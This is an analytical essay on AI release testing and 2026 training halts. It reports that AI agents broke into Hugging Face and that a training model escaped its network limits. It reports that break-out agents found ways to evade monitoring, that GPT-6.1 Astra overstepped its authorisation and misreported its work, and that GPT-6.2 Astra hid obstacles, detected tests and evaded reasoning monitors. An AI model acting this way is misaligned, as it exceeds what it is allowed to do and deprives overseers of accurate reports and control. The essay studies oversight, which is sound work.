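The Indian Express's *‘Grok hasn’t driven anyone to suicide, ChatGPT has’* (2026) describes a series of lawsuits since filed against OpenAI, which allege that ChatGPT's manipulative way of conversing damaged several users' mental health and led some, including teenagers, to kill themselves. These were still allegations when the article appeared, ahead of the Musk trial in April 2026. Even if the courts accept them, that would not show that the week of preparedness tests was too short, because those tests looked for abilities that could cause mass harm. A second week would probably have revealed little about what months of conversation can do to one vulnerable person.

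### The GPT-4o update, April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's own review, published on 2 May, mentions neither a deadline nor a rival.

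The fault could harm users. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites an exchange from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT to celebrate hunger pangs and dizziness, and it did. OpenAI acknowledged that the updated model also fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first notice about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

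The flattery came from reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes favour answers that agree with them. This signal and other changes had each looked beneficial by themselves, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

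The combined model then went through four kinds of check:

- Automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and of personality and general usefulness, mostly gave good results.
- Safety tests with the power to block a launch dealt mainly with harm by malicious users.
- In an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their ratings and behaviour with those of other users, people seemed to like the update.
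- Experienced staff talked to the model at length, and some said that it "felt" slightly off.

None of the release checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave discourage it, staff had been discussing the risk for some time, and the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of this had become part of the decision process. The uneasy testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the good metrics than to the testers' vague misgivings, and later called this "the wrong call".

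A longer A/B test of the same kind might have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. Suppose users' ratings overstate the quality of a flattering model by some amount *b*. With *n* users, the random error in the average rating is proportional to 1/√*n*, so four times as many users would halve it, but *b* would stay the same. OpenAI needed a different measurement, such as giving the model a set of bad ideas and counting how often it praised them.

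Extra time could have helped if OpenAI had used it differently. The company admitted in its first notice that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. If people tire of flattery, following the same users for several weeks might have shown it. Even a few days would have let someone ask the uneasy testers what was bothering them and write a test for it. But OpenAI would have had to treat their unease as a reason to wait. It has since promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the only evidence is qualitative, and to add sycophancy tests to its release checks.

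Willison (2025) found OpenAI's first notice "relatively thin" but compared the longer review to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails. The review is credible on its main point because a company gains little by inventing such a mistake. But OpenAI chose what to disclose. It didn't publish the A/B results or the testers' comments, and it didn't say who approved the launch or how long the checks took. Outsiders can't tell how strong the testers' unease was or whether the team was in a hurry.

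### Comparing the cases

Microsoft faced pressure from competition and GPT-4o's testers faced a fixed date, but there is no direct evidence of either pressure for the April update. In all three cases, the people who had doubts lacked a test result that the company had agreed in advance would stop the launch. OpenAI gave Microsoft a prediction, GPT-4o's testers complained about the procedure, and the staff who tried the April update relied on a feeling. Such objections are easy to override when a rival is moving, the launch has a date or the numbers look good. The only known advance agreement about how to handle bad news was the fallback plan for GPT-4o, which did not include a delay.

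The cases also give some support to Mehdi's view that companies learn by releasing. Users found the faults in Bing and in the April update within days, and Microsoft and OpenAI acted quickly. This works when users notice the harm and talk about it, and when a rollback can repair it. It would not work for the dangers that the preparedness team was testing for in May 2024, because someone who gets a chatbot's help with a biological weapon won't report it.

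All three cases are well known because something went wrong or insiders complained, which makes it easy to overrate the warnings. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, and it did not report how its testers had felt about the other updates. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers feel uneasy about every bad update and half of the good ones. Out of 100 updates, they would be uneasy about 55, of which only 10 would be bad, so an uneasy tester would be right about 18% of the time. That might justify a few more days of investigation, but hardly cancelling the update. To find the real figure, companies would have to record their testers' misgivings before every launch, including those that turn out well.

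## AI training runs and releases that were delayed, restricted or stopped

In 2026 developers held models back several times, in some cases halting training that had already begun. They made a few of these decisions before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July and most afterwards, which matters when judging the developers' reasons.

### Restrictions before the July break-in

In the spring, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. A developer that restricts a model this way gives up selling it to everyone else, but can still use it internally and sell its older models.

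In June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, reports that Sam Altman told staff on 24 June that the model would go first to a short list of trusted partners, with the government "approving access customer by customer". Stan describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The request came out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, which were worried that a capable model could be misused.

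OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 "High" for cybersecurity in its own tests, below the Critical level. It wrote in the model's system card that it had built its safeguards to deliver the models safely and at scale. The pressure to go slowly therefore came from outside the company, and was based on a forecast of misuse rather than an incident.

### The August pause and the release of GPT-6 Astra

One of OpenAI's two reasons to slow down in August was the break-in at Hugging Face, which also affected four other services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

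OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then immediately stopped its most advanced models from working in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, while engineers strengthened the isolation of the training environments and attacked them to look for weaknesses. The engineers also extended the monitoring, which had concentrated on the uses OpenAI considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

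Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the other reason came from planned tests of Astra, which was not involved in the break-in. Over a few days in early August, internal tests showed large gains in the model's coding and cybersecurity abilities. These results and experts' assessments led OpenAI to warn on 7 August about the Critical level. The company's framework then required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a frontier company slowing a model specifically because of cybersecurity concerns.

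OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it didn't say how much they cost. It estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use, an expense that continues after the pause ends.

When OpenAI published this account on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many jobs involving Astra were also waiting to move into more secure environments, with priority given to safety research. On 28 August, OpenAI restarted a large run, apparently the same one. It had said it would first use smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check the safeguards, but it had not said what results would be good enough. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI got the evidence it wanted before restarting or accepted less.

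OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the slowdown. It had not published an earlier launch date, so it is unclear how many of those days were a delay. Organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme got the model first, and paying customers were to get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The limits on advanced cybersecurity work were meant to last longer than this staged rollout. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools for customers, at what it called "significant compute cost".

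The break-in also led OpenAI to write a new test. According to the company's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, testers give a model a difficult or impossible task and check whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its permitted target 48% of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra's perfect score may not carry over to other situations, because the test is modelled on one incident. The UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

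### The September pause

Anthropic also paused some of its training environments in 2026, and Meta delayed a model in its Muse series. OpenAI soon had to stop again.

On 20 September, a model that OpenAI was training got past the limits on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the company did not stop the run until about two and a half hours later, Mint reported. Under rules OpenAI described in August, staff who receive one of the most serious alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Either the system did not class this alert as one of the most serious, or staff took much longer than the rules allowed.

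This halt was broader than the one in August. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models, and stopped using them with tools. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", as quoted by Beaumont in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*. The company restarted on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The halt therefore seems to have begun on 20 September, the day of the incident, five days before OpenAI disclosed it.

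OpenAI used the time to tighten its network restrictions and then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them leave their isolated environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and concluded that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

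This is better evidence than a promise to be careful, because OpenAI looked for failures and found some. But "trivially" doesn't rule out a route that takes more effort. The agents found these holes only weeks after OpenAI had strengthened and attacked the same kind of defences in August. The newer agents may have been better at finding holes, or the August work may have missed them. Either way, OpenAI had resumed training in August with weaker defences than it thought.

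The public did not learn the reasons for the October restart until 23 October, three weeks later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the day before, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had published their own findings from a pilot review earlier in the year. They had found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

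The pause had at least one benefit for people outside OpenAI. During the break-out tests, the company found and reported a flaw in a widely used data compression tool, whose maintainers then released updated versions.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled a launch during this training pause. On 28 September it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. OpenAI said that a different model had reached the public chatbot. It based the decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra on planned internal tests.

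Saachi Jain, by then OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. It also fell short in how it reported its work to users. Mint reported that in tests the model sometimes continued a project without asking for permission or used outside tools when this was unsafe, and did not always describe its actions accurately. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the Journal found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor.

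Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorisation and keeping it from being lazy. A lazy model gives up when a task becomes difficult, and GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Suppose a user asks an agent to update some customer records and one of the files is locked. A lazy agent gives up, while one that is too persistent might look for a colleague's password and open the file. If training rewards only finished tasks, it rewards using the password over giving up, so the same training that teaches a model to work around harmless obstacles can also teach it to ignore a prohibition.

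An agent could avoid both laziness and unauthorised action by stopping to ask, but somebody would then have to answer, and OpenAI had designed GPT-6.1 Astra to handle long tasks with little human help. The trade-off is real for this kind of product, even if better training could reduce it. It explains less about the model's inaccurate reports, because an agent can work hard at a task and still report accurately which steps it skipped. One possible link is that a scoring system that can't detect a skipped step will reward a report that hides it, but Jain's quoted remarks don't give a cause.

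Even a rare fault of this kind can matter, because an agent that oversteps once in 10,000 tasks will overstep about 100 times a day if customers give it a million tasks a day. OpenAI has not published how often GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped or what rate would have been acceptable, so it is hard to tell how far the model fell below OpenAI's standard, or whether OpenAI had written that standard down before it saw the results.

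Outside researchers welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout but wanted more information. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared OpenAI to a carmaker that knows its brakes sometimes fail, and found it peculiar that anyone would debate whether to release the product. He also acknowledged that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. That weakens his comparison, since most people already know what happens when brakes fail. His point about groups of agents is harder to answer. Agents increasingly work together, and testing each one alone can't always predict how the group will behave, so one agent's slight disregard for limits could grow as it interacts with others.

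Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at the University of Oxford, called it "great news" that companies are willing to stop a release, but he wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how OpenAI had made its decision. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may leave the underlying cause in place. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield thought that governments should set enforceable limits and that slowing down was not the main issue.

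David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, thinks AI companies should manage any safety risks themselves, according to CBS News. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra supports his view, because the company acted on a problem that its own staff found. Barez objects that nobody outside the company can check whether the same staff would have prevailed if the launch had mattered more.

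News organisations disagreed about whether OpenAI had cancelled or delayed the model. Beaumont called it a delay. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release but would keep the underlying model and give it more reinforcement learning for later versions. The next Astra, GPT-6.2, came out on 17 November, the date of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, so customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned for an upgrade.

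GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. This resembles one of the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI said it was investigating the cause, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi, a blogger who reviews system cards, argues that similar alignment scores are therefore a sign of losing ground, because the tests are becoming more misleading.

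OpenAI was stricter about cybersecurity. In one of its tests, GPT-6.2 Astra exploited recently disclosed browser flaws to run its own code in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI responded by tightening the default limits so much that the new model is less useful than the old one even for permitted security work. It also built a central system, Control Room, that monitors the models' tasks inside the company and can stop them.

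### Two readings of the halts

Several cases here support the view that developers can stop despite competition. OpenAI slowed Astra because of a test result and a rule it had adopted years earlier. On the day its main rival, Anthropic, launched Claude Sonnet 5.5, OpenAI announced that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview months before the Hugging Face break-in, and it has since postponed pretraining its next model.

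A sceptic could argue that OpenAI stopped only when its failures were public, its rivals were also slowing down and the halts were short. All of OpenAI's known voluntary halts in 2026 came after the July break-in. Launching GPT-6.1 Astra would also have brought the company more trouble than usual. By the time OpenAI shelved the model, Altman and Amodei had both called for slower development, and AI executives were due to meet Trump the next day. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on attacks by AI agents, and Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from releasing new models without outside safety checks, according to Asianet Newsable.

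OpenAI could also afford to wait. It had new models to sell, having launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and then GPT-6 Sol and Luna, as *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes. When GPT-6.2 Astra came out, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It is less clear whether the halts reduced OpenAI's lead. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on an index of AI capabilities from the research group Epoch, though Anthropic had previously trailed. The halts may have helped Anthropic catch up, but thezvi suggests that Anthropic may also have gained resources and changed its focus.

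Developers sometimes restrict or stop a release without waiting for an incident. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview without a public disaster to prompt it, and planned tests led to two of OpenAI's decisions. But incidents can also lead developers to write these tests. The Hugging Face break-in led OpenAI to write a test of whether models go beyond their permission, and GPT-6.1 Astra fell short in this respect. If it failed that test, then a planned test stopped the launch, but the test existed only because of the earlier incident.

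The halts show that a leading developer can accept a delay of several weeks. It is much less certain that one would accept a delay of several months, or even a few weeks while a rival was pulling ahead and the public was not paying attention.

If test results drive these decisions, similar results should lead to similar decisions, whatever is in the news and whatever rivals are doing. The companies' launch records from before July 2026 would help to check this, because they could show how many models had missed an internal standard and how many of those the companies released anyway. The records would have to include the standard set before the results came in, because a company that sets it afterwards can place it just above or below the model's score.

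It would also help to see a developer halt under worse conditions, for instance by holding back a finished model for three months while a competitor sold a better one. A pause extended because the repairs had failed would also be informative. OpenAI's condition for resuming in September, that it be "confident" in its safeguards, was too vague for outsiders to tell whether it had faced that choice.

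GPT-6.2 Astra could provide a smaller test of whether OpenAI kept to its standard. OpenAI released it days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, when public attention had had seven weeks to move on from GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI could publish both models' scores on the same tests of whether they stay within their permissions and report honestly. A clear improvement would suggest that OpenAI had kept to its standard, while similar scores would suggest that it had lowered the standard to release a model.

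## Models of how long one decision-maker should keep testing

A developer who runs *n* tests on a model and sees no failures may still have missed a fault. If the fault appears in each test independently with probability *p*, all *n* tests miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A fault that appears in 1% of tests therefore has about a 60% chance of going unseen in 50 tests and about a 5% chance in 300.

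The bound of 3/*n* on the failure rate after *n* tests without a failure comes from the same formula. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* tests would be more than 95%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/*n*.

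How worried the developer should be after clean tests depends on what it believed beforehand. Suppose it thought there was a 10% chance that the model had a fault that appears in 1% of tests, and that otherwise the model had no fault. After 300 clean tests, the chance of a fault falls to about 0.5%. If the developer had started at 50%, perhaps because the model was of a new kind, the chance would fall to about 5%.

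AI test results are rarely independent. In *Knowing When to Stop*, a UK AI Security Institute paper, Pilditch (2026) points out that they come in nested groups, with several answers to each prompt and several prompts in each task. Suppose a tester writes ten prompts, runs 30 reworded versions of each, and sees no failures. If the model treats all versions of a prompt alike, only ten of the 300 results are independent, and they rule out failure rates above about 26% rather than 1%.

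The tests may also be unlike real use. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, 3/*n* limits its failure rate in tests but not with customers. Attackers make this worse because they look for the inputs most likely to cause failures. The 3/*n* limit also depends on someone noticing every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging harm in medical studies, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked before believing a report of no harm. If an AI developer's monitors catch only half of all failures, a clean record limits the true rate to 6/*n* rather than 3/*n*.

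### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

A tester who fixes the number of tests in advance may go on long after the answer is clear. During the Second World War, a US Navy captain complained to government statisticians that the standard way to compare two projectiles required a set number of firings, perhaps 1,000, even if an experienced officer could see much earlier which was better. The statistician Abraham Wald solved the problem with sequential testing, which he described in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (Wald, 1945). The investigator decides how much risk of each kind of error to accept, reviews the evidence after every observation, and stops when it is strong enough to choose.

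For example, a tester might want to distinguish a model that fails 1% of the time from one that fails 5% of the time, with about a 5% risk of error either way. A failure is five times as likely if the model is the worse one, so each failure multiplies the evidence against the model by five. Each clean run multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. The tester stops when the evidence reaches 19 to 1 in either direction. The tester therefore accepts the model if the first 72 runs are all clean, and rejects it if two of the first eight runs fail. A test of fixed size with the same limits on error needs about 180 runs. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that, for a choice between two exact hypotheses like these, no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

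Pilditch has written software that applies sequential stopping to AI tests, ending a test once the range of plausible values for its score is narrow enough. In nine trial settings, it cut between 57% and 97% of the planned runs and changed scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. This supports OpenAI's argument that testers can do some of their work faster than they used to, at least when they are measuring an average.

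Stopping early is riskier when the tester is looking for something rare. A tester has a 55% chance of missing a fault that occurs in 1% of runs if they stop after 60, even though about 60 clean runs narrow the plausible failure rate to between 0 and 5% by the rule of three, which may look precise enough. When a model's measured success rate is below 1%, as it might be on a dangerous task, Pilditch's software treats the range as five times wider than it is, which delays stopping until about 300 clean runs. None of the nine settings had a score low enough to trigger this precaution, so he checked it separately. In a simulation, he also found that ranges meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

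A narrow range is useful only if it helps somebody decide. Decision theorists measure the value of information by how much better a decision-maker expects to do with it than without it. *Sequential Decisions*, a set of lecture slides, gives the basic theorem that it is better to wait for evidence if it is free and might change the decision. Evidence that could not change the decision has no value by this measure. OpenAI's fallback plan for GPT-4o limited the value of its final tests by limiting how much they could change the decision.

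Waiting is seldom free. A developer should therefore keep testing until the next week's expected reduction in loss falls below the cost of delay.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous fault, and releasing it with the fault would cause a loss of 100. Releasing it immediately has an expected loss of 10. If the fault is present, each week of testing has a 50% chance of finding it, and engineers can then fix it without adding to the loss. If each week of delay adds a loss of *c*, the expected loss from releasing the model after *t* weeks of testing is 10 × 0.5ᵗ + *ct*.

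| Weeks of testing | Chance of releasing the fault | Total loss if *c* = 1 | Total loss if *c* = 3 | Developer's loss if it bears half the harm and *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 | 5% | 6 | **8** | 3.5 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 4.5 | 8.5 | **3.25** |
| 3 | 1.25% | **4.25** | 10.25 | 3.63 |
| 4 | 0.63% | 4.63 | 12.63 | 4.31 |

If each week of delay causes a loss of 1, the best choice is to test for three weeks. The third week reduces the expected harm by 1.25, which is more than the loss from delay, but the fourth would reduce it by only 0.63. After three weeks, the chance of wrongful release is 1.25%. If each week of delay causes a loss of 3, the developer should stop after one week, when the chance is 5%. That is four times the risk, but accepting it isn't a mistake if the loss from delay really is that large. A rise in wrongful releases therefore doesn't by itself show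 that time pressure has made decisions worse.

A developer may stop testing too early if its losses differ from society's. A developer that bears only half the harm does best for itself by testing for two weeks, which doubles the chance of wrongful release to 2.5%. The total loss to everyone rises only from 4.25 to 4.5, because the shorter test also avoids a week's loss from delay. The total loss rises more if delay hurts the developer much more than it hurts society. Suppose instead that the developer loses 3 for each week of delay because it fears a rival will release first, while society loses only 1 because customers can buy a similar model from the rival. The developer then stops after one week, and society's loss is 6.

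A fixed launch date after one week would have the same result even if delay cost the developer only 1. A launch date after three weeks would do no harm.

*When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) includes a general proof that increasing the weight on delay never makes the best stopping time later, provided that the loss from delay is added to the other losses. But the best time may change in jumps. In the example, any weekly loss from delay between 0.63 and 1.25 leads to three weeks of testing, so competition could grow somewhat fiercer without changing the best time, and then a small further increase could shorten it by a week. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic model of AI release, the best period before release also shrinks in steps as the loss from delay grows, and it is longer when the new AI system is a bigger advance on the last one.

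A developer doesn't know the true numbers, but moderate errors in estimating them add little to the expected loss in this model. Doubling the possible harm to 200 adds just one week to the best testing time, because each week of testing halves the remaining risk. Large errors matter more, and underestimating the harm is worse than overestimating it. If the possible harm is really 10,000, the best choice is nine weeks, with a total expected loss of about 11. A developer that believed it was 100 and stopped after three weeks would face an expected loss of 128. If the possible harm is really 100, testing for nine weeks instead of three raises the expected loss only from 4.25 to about 9. When the worst outcome might be far worse than expected, it is safer to err towards longer testing.

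### A rule from ordinary software

Dalal and Mallows published a similar rule for ordinary software in 1988, which *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016) explains and tries out. They assume a program contains an unknown number of bugs and that testers find each one after a random time. If testers find a share *μ* of the remaining bugs each day, and have found *k* after *t* days, the expected number still hidden is *k*/(*e*^(*μt*) − 1). Multiplying this by *μ* gives the number they can expect to find the next day. Testing should stop when another day of testing and delay would cost more than it would save by fixing that many bugs before release instead of afterwards.

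In a simulated program with 1,250 bugs, the rule stopped testing after 82 days, when testers had found 989. Its estimate that about 261 remained was correct. It left that many because the example assumed that finding a bug before release saved only a fifth of the cost of a testing day. If it saved a whole day's cost, the rule would extend testing to roughly 160 days and leave about 50 bugs.

This approach improves on the invented example by letting testers learn from the rate at which they find bugs. If they are still finding many, many probably remain. This works poorly for a developer looking for one catastrophic fault, because there may be nothing to count until it is too late. The 2016 note also acknowledges that bugs do not turn up independently of one another and that fixing one often creates more. Both weaknesses apply to AI as well.

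### When a release cannot be undone

Waiting can be valuable even if nobody fixes any problems, because the developer can learn whether to release the model at all. Suppose a developer is considering publishing a model's weights. There is a 90% chance that publication will bring lasting benefits worth 10 and a 10% chance that it will do lasting harm of 50, so the expected value is 4. Publishing now rather than in a month adds a benefit of 1.

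If the developer will learn nothing during the month, it should publish now, for an expected value of 5. If a month of testing would show for certain whether publication would be harmful, the developer could wait, publish only if the result was good, and expect 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is 4 more than it would expect from publishing now.

The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced the idea behind this calculation, and Henry developed it independently in the same year. They studied decisions such as whether to build on wild land, which is hard to restore. Their "quasi-option value" is the amount by which the chance to learn increases the value of waiting. In the example it is 5, the value of waiting with the test (9) minus the value of waiting without it (4). Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book on investment popularized in business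 economics the related idea that a company may be right to postpone an irreversible investment that already looks profitable. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examines how the two ideas are related.

According to the OECD, quasi-option value depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. If publication were reversible, the developer in the example could publish now, collect the extra 1, and withdraw the model if the test went badly, for an expected value of 10. A company therefore has more reason to wait before publishing weights than before offering access to a model on its own servers, although even hosted access is only partly reversible.

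A developer should sometimes publish a model's weights even though it can never take them back. If publishing a month early were worth 6 instead of 1, for example, publishing now would be worth 10, and the developer should go ahead. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that Arrow and Fisher never claimed that irreversibility always justifies waiting. They also warn against adding quasi-option value as a separate benefit to a complete analysis, which already includes it by properly accounting for future learning. Delay can also do irreversible harm, such as the death of a patient whom a faster medical advance would have saved.

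### When only release reveals the faults

In that example, the developer could learn everything it needed before publication. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, similarly assume that society learns about a technology's risks over time, and conclude that it should adopt the technology gradually. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and considers the opposite case, in which harm shows up only when people use the technology, and is more likely to be discovered the more widely they use it.

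His model has two periods. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, but there is a 30% chance that it is harmful and also causes damage of 4 in each. Both periods count equally. Full adoption in the first period has an expected value of 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2, so a cautious regulator might refuse it. But adoption reveals whether the AI is harmful. If the regulator can then reverse it, the second period has an expected value of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, which brings the total to 0.5. Society does better by accepting a small expected loss in the first period to learn whether the AI is harmful.

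If adoption is irreversible, the same decision is worth −0.4, so refusing is better. A partial start can still be best when the risk is lower. With a 20% chance of harm, the best choice in this example is to adopt about two-thirds of the way in the first period and go further only if no harm appears.

Whether Gans's case applies to a particular AI fault is an empirical question. Fisher and Hanemann faced the same question about developing land. Nobody can be sure how much oil lies off the coast of California without drilling, though a few exploratory wells may be enough to find out. Researchers can learn whether a wild plant has medicinal uses without clearing the land where it grows. Testers can likewise measure a model's ability to exploit a software flaw in a laboratory. The effects of months of conversation on vulnerable users are more like the oil, because learning about them probably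 requires letting some people use the model.

Staged release is the equivalent of drilling a few wells. How much the developer learns depends on how rare the fault is. If it affects one user in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that none of the first 1,000 users will encounter it, and it takes about 30,000 users to reduce that chance to 5%. How much the developer learns also depends on who the first users are, because a developer that starts with trusted security companies will learn little about what criminals would do with the model.

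In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine learning from use with learning over time. In their model, a company knows at least as much about a technology as its regulator does, but it may bear less of the harm or receive more of the gains than society as a whole. They prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result by capping how far the company can expand the technology in each period and adjusting the cap as the regulator learns more. They call this an "adaptive speed limit". The company can still go more slowly if it has private reasons for concern.

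This is the strongest theoretical support here for staged release, but it doesn't provide a timetable. To set the cap, the regulator must first work out its own best path, which requires some idea of how quickly evidence will arrive. The proof also concerns the result the regulator can guarantee without knowing how the company learns, which may be well below what it could achieve if it knew.

### Where the models can mislead

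The testing example assumes that testers can find every fault. Suppose instead that a quarter of dangerous faults are undetectable by any available test. The chance of wrongful release then stays above 2.5% however long testing lasts. The best testing time also falls from three weeks to two, because each week of testing now reveals less. A developer that learns its tests have such a gap should therefore stop repeating them sooner and spend the time designing different tests or limiting who can use the model.

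After three weeks, a developer unaware of the gap will think the chance of wrongful release is 1.25% when it is about 3.4%. OpenAI's checks on its April 2025 update to GPT-4o had such a gap for sycophancy.

The week-by-week rule also assumes that each week of testing finds less than the one before, but real testing may start slowly. Suppose testers spend two weeks building their tools and find nothing, then have an 80% chance of finding any fault in the third week. A developer that considers only whether the next week of testing would lower its expected loss will never start, and faces an expected loss of 10. Three full weeks would reduce that to 5, with 2 from faults the testers might miss and 3 from the weeks spent testing. The developer has to compare whole plans, including the option of stopping early if the tools don't work. *The Value of Sequential Information* makes the related point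 that a first piece of evidence is worth more than its direct effect on the decision, because it also helps the decision-maker judge whether to gather more.

Extra time may also produce less safety than expected. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a company that must limit the monthly risk of an AI catastrophe without falling too far behind schedule. In its scenario, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the limit, so safety research has to halve the risk almost six times. If the company devotes all its computing power to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. The company has 30 months, but it also needs computing power to develop the model. If the research were half as productive, the halvings alone would take about 34 months, and no division of computing power would allow the company to meet both the risk limit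 and the deadline.

Gan bases the scenario on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, and writes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. His figures are therefore useful mainly for showing how much depends on that unknown. A two-week pause involves the same uncertainty on a smaller scale, because its value depends on what the engineers fix, which they can't know when it begins.

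All these calculations also assume that the decision-maker will act on what it learns. In the testing example, engineers repair every fault that testers find. Microsoft, by contrast, had complaints from its trial in India before it launched Bing chat, and still did not limit the length of conversations. A company that would release a model whatever the tests found gains nothing from another week of testing, so its first problem is how it makes decisions.

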